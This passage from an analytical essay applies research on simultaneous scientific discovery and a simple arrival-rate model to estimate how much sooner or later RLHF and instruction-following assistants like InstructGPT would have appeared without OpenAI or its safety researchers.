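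Bikard tried to find simultaneous discoveries without relying on anyone's opinion of which ideas are the same. When scientists think two teams deserve equal credit, they tend to cite both papers side by side. He therefore searched for pairs of papers with no author in common that later papers usually cited together, and always side by side when they did. He narrowed about 17 million pairs that had been cited together at least once to 720.

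The two papers in a pair appeared 1.8 months apart on average, and 373 of the pairs appeared in the same month. The average for the other 347 was therefore

720 × 1.8 ÷ 347 = 3.7 months.

The gaps of three months for Deep TAMER and zero for the Darmstadt group look quite ordinary compared with these. So does the three-month gap between OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite.

But Bikard could only find short gaps, because he excluded any two papers published more than one calendar year apart. Journals had also printed 267 of the pairs in the same issue. Editors sometimes arrange this to share the credit, so those teams may have finished at different times. Some pairs may not have been independent either. Bikard interviewed ten discoverers chosen at random. Nine brought up the other team's paper without prompting, and the tenth said someone had stolen his idea. Almost all of the papers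 that he could classify were in the life sciences, where publication is slower than in machine learning.

### Why the lists make discoveries look inevitable

A list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out every discovery that was made only once. As Clancy puts it, such a list shows that simultaneous discovery is possible, not that it is common.

Bikard describes a simple model by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price that illustrates the size of this error. A thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, no one reaches for 368 of the apples, one man reaches for each of another 368, and two or more reach for each of the remaining 264. Someone who lists only the apples that several men reached for has 264 examples, and each would still have been picked if any one of the men had been absent. But the men picked 632 apples, and 368 of these, or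 58 percent, had a single picker and would otherwise have stayed on the tree. (Bikard gives 37 percent, but that is the share of men who have an apple to themselves.) With only 100 men, the share of picked apples with a single picker rises to 95 percent.

The 368 untouched apples stand for discoveries that nobody made and no historian can list. Simonton called these "nulltons" and took them as evidence that discoveries aren't inevitable.

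Merton is the best-known defender of the view that discoveries are inevitable, but in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) he admitted that this holds only under conditions that are still poorly understood. Historians usually know which scientists solved a problem but not how many others were trying. He warned that if funders cut the number who try, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Skepticism about RLHF before 2017 could have had the same effect.

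Merton nevertheless thought that discoveries with a single known discoverer were mostly cases in which the winner had beaten everyone else to it. His evidence, as the historian of science Brooke describes it, was partly how much scientists worry about being first. Their worry seems justified over a career but not for any one project. In a 1966 survey of scientists that Clancy discusses, 63 percent had lost a race to publish at least once, but only 1.2 percent had already lost one on their current project. Clancy assumes that the scientists were on average halfway through, which makes the risk about 2.5 percent per project. Someone who does 40 projects in a career then has a chance of

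1 − 0.975^40 = 64 percent

of losing at least one race. Nearly two thirds of scientists can therefore have a story about a rival even though the great majority of projects have none.

### Rivals who never show up

The figure of 2.5 percent may also be too low, because it leaves out people who would have made the discovery but heard about it first. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post about mathematical proofs, contains a model of this. Rivals arrive at random at an average rate λ per year, and news of the result takes u years to spread. After that, nobody's work counts as independent. The chance of seeing at least one independent rival is

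1 − e^(−λ × u).

If a rival would make the discovery every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and news of it spreads in three months (u = 0.25), the chance that a rival makes it before hearing of it is 1 − e^(−0.125), or 12 percent. In the other 88 percent of cases, only one team makes the discovery and seems irreplaceable, although somebody else would have made it after two years on average.

The same model can shorten the wait implied by Clancy's figures. The 27-year wait for an even chance of rediscovery assumes that rivals have a full year to appear. If news of a result ends that period after three months, the same 2.5 percent implies a rediscovery rate four times as high, and the even chance comes after about seven years.

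Machine learning researchers post their papers online and read each other's quickly, so u is small. The sociologists Brannigan and Wanner, whose theory Bikard summarizes, expected simultaneous discoveries to become rarer and closer together in time as communication improved. The fact that no independent team did what OpenAI did in 2020 is therefore only weak evidence that the delay would have been long.

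Waits can still be very long when communication fails. Clancy quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America he thought might help. After the Cold War, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Recognized simultaneous discoveries are typically a month or two apart, but in general the wait for a second discoverer can be anything from weeks to decades.

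The wait is probably shorter for important ideas. In the protein data Clancy reports, papers on proteins that several teams had worked out received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins.

The September 2019 coincidence may not have been luck. In a 2020 summary of his research, Bikard writes that people have the same ideas "because they live in the same world". The Darmstadt group started from BERT and OpenAI from GPT-2, both released within the previous year. Once good pretrained text models existed, more than one group could see that they might predict human judgments of text.

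### From gaps to a delay

The arrival model can also run in the other direction. If rivals arrive at an average rate λ per year, the chance that none has arrived after t years is e^(−λ × t), which gives the following waits in months:

| Average rate of arrival | One chance in four by | Even chance by | Three chances in four by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 a year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 a year | 3 | 8 | 17 |
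| 1 every two years | 7 | 17 | 33 |
| 1 every four years | 14 | 33 | 67 |

Each range below runs from the "one chance in four" column to the "three chances in four" column, so it has an even chance of containing the true delay if the rate is right. The rates are judgments, so the ranges based on them are too.

The record gives some guidance on how often teams outside OpenAI would have produced such results. The tools for the 2017 result existed from about 2016, and nobody else combined them in roughly 18 months. The chance of a gap that long would have been 5 percent if rivals had been arriving at two a year, 22 percent at one a year, and 47 percent at one every two years. For preference training of large models that write text, no clearly independent team appeared in the 30 months after September 2019. The chance of that is 8 percent at one a year and 29 percent at one every two years, but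 OpenAI's papers may have led some rivals to work on something else.

A rate of one every two years therefore seems reasonable for each of the first three results if none of OpenAI's safety researchers had worked on them. This is about five times the rate Clancy supposes for important ideas in general, because several groups were already one step away from these results, including the one that built Deep TAMER, the translation researchers and DeepMind's safety team. For the assistant, one a year seems more reasonable, since Google and DeepMind were both adapting large models for conversation by early 2022.

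The rate would have been higher if the safety researchers had stayed together in a laboratory with plenty of computing power. The 2017 project apparently took them less than half a year, so two a year is plausible for that result. Their first project on text ran far behind schedule, so one a year is more realistic for the 2019 and 2020 results. The estimate for the assistant is two a year, because the researchers would have been adding to work that others had already begun.

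### If OpenAI had never existed

Without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-2 and no GPT-3, so the delay has two parts:

delay = wait for a suitable model + wait for a team.

The first part of the delay is zero for the 2017 result, since DeepMind and others had built the necessary tools or could easily replace them. It would probably have been short for the 2019 and 2020 results. Google had trained T5, a text model with 11 billion parameters, by late 2019, and OpenAI's largest summarization model had 6.7 billion. But nobody would have had GPT-2 to show how well such a model could write, so the estimate includes six months for slower interest.

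The delay allowed for the assistant is also six months. The language model behind LaMDA existed by September 2021. If GPT-3 sped up Google's work by a year, then without GPT-3 Google would have had that model in September 2022, six months after InstructGPT.

These ranges, in months, are judgments:

| Result | Safety researchers together at Google or DeepMind | Safety researchers scattered or working on other problems | Input that matters most |
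| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep reinforcement learning from comparisons | 2 to 8 | 7 to 33 | Whether Christiano and Amodei work with Leike |
| Preference training of a language model | 9 to 23 | 13 to 39 | Whether somebody influential insists on working with text |
| The same at large scale | 9 to 23 | 13 to 39 | Whether the team continues after disappointing early results |
| Instruction-following assistant | 8 to 14 | 9 to 23 | When Google or DeepMind trains a model the size of GPT-3 |

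For example, at a rate of one team a year, the wait for a team would be 3 to 17 months. Adding six months for the model makes the delay 9 to 23 months, which would put the 2019 result between June 2020 and August 2021.

These people could plausibly have worked at Google, since Amodei and Brown had ties to Google Brain. Christiano published his first post on the subject in 2015, well before he joined OpenAI full-time, so he would have brought the idea with him.

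Irving may have mattered more than anyone else to the 2019 result. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important place to study alignment. If Irving had worked somewhere without language models, or had focused on debate, Christiano's team might have spent another year or two on games and robots.

Universities would have been a good substitute for OpenAI only in some cases. The 2017 Atari experiments were cheap enough that Christiano could have run them as an academic with a few collaborators. For the 2020 result, he would have needed a company to release a large language model or give him access to one.

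Merton thought that other scientists would eventually make a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them. His view may describe this scenario better than the idea of one replacement team does. Without OpenAI, the Darmstadt group might have supplied the learned reward, Jaques the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and Google the model itself. But somebody would have had to notice that these pieces belonged together. Merton also warned that a published result can go unnoticed until someone rediscovers it, and Kreutzer's 2018 paper doesn't seem to have persuaded any large company to try the method.

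### If OpenAI had existed but done no safety research

In this scenario GPT-2 and GPT-3 arrive on time and there is no extra wait for a model. What the world lacks is the group that trained them on human preferences. These ranges, again in months, are also judgments:

| Result | Safety researchers together at DeepMind or Google | Safety researchers scattered or working on other problems | Input that matters most |
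| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep reinforcement learning from comparisons | 2 to 8 | 7 to 33 | Whether Christiano and Amodei work with Leike |
| Preference training of a language model | 3 to 17 | 7 to 33 | Whether another laboratory takes up text after GPT-2 |
| The same at large scale | 3 to 17 | 7 to 33 | Whether a laboratory lets safety researchers use its largest models |
| Instruction-following assistant | 2 to 8 | 3 to 17 | Whether John Schulman, or someone like him, builds it for commercial reasons |

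If the researchers had gone to DeepMind, the delay to the 2020 result would probably have been nearer the 17-month end of the range than the three-month end, because DeepMind was slow to build a language model of GPT-3's size. A smaller model would have been enough, but they would have had to find or train one.

Without the safety team, OpenAI's own commercial staff would have been the most likely to build an assistant like InstructGPT. InstructGPT grew out of the safety team, when some of Christiano's colleagues began to apply the summarization method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that work in a separate team. Without them, OpenAI would still have had customers who complained that GPT-3 didn't do what they asked, and contractors could still have written good example answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those examples was an obvious next step, so a usable assistant might have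 arrived just as early, and the RLHF version somewhat later.

The disagreement between Christiano and Habryka can also be expressed as different rates. Someone who agrees with Christiano that plenty of people would have done RLHF once it mattered might choose a rate of two a year for the assistant, which gives a delay of two to eight months. Someone who gives more weight to Habryka's observation that companies didn't build RLHF pipelines might choose one every four years, which gives a delay of 14 to 67 months. The upper end of that range would put the assistant in September or October 2027, which is difficult to believe because somebody would presumably have noticed sooner that customers preferred some answers to others.

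The arrival model keeps the rate constant, but interest in RLHF would have grown as language models got better, because companies would have had more to gain from it. The upper ends of the ranges are therefore probably too high, especially for the 2019 and 2020 results. The lower ends are less affected, since there was less time for interest to grow.

### How much a few people change the answer

The timing of the 2017 result depends mostly on whether Christiano, Amodei and Leike worked together, and hardly at all on whether OpenAI existed. The result has an even chance of arriving within four months if they stayed together, and within 17 months if they were separated. These figures are the same in both scenarios.

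If OpenAI exists, the same change in where people worked increases the assistant's delay by only about four months, from four to eight. Removing OpenAI adds six months in either case because its model would be missing. By 2022, the size and release dates of large language models mattered more than who had studied alignment in 2017.

The language-model results of 2019 and 2020 depended on both OpenAI's existence and the researchers working together. If OpenAI had existed but the researchers had worked together elsewhere, the results would have had an even chance of appearing within about eight months of their actual dates. Without OpenAI and with the researchers scattered, that rises to 6 + 17 = 23 months. A team that was late with its first preference-trained language model would probably also have been late with the larger one, since OpenAI needed to learn from its mistakes with contractors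 on the first project to get the second one right.
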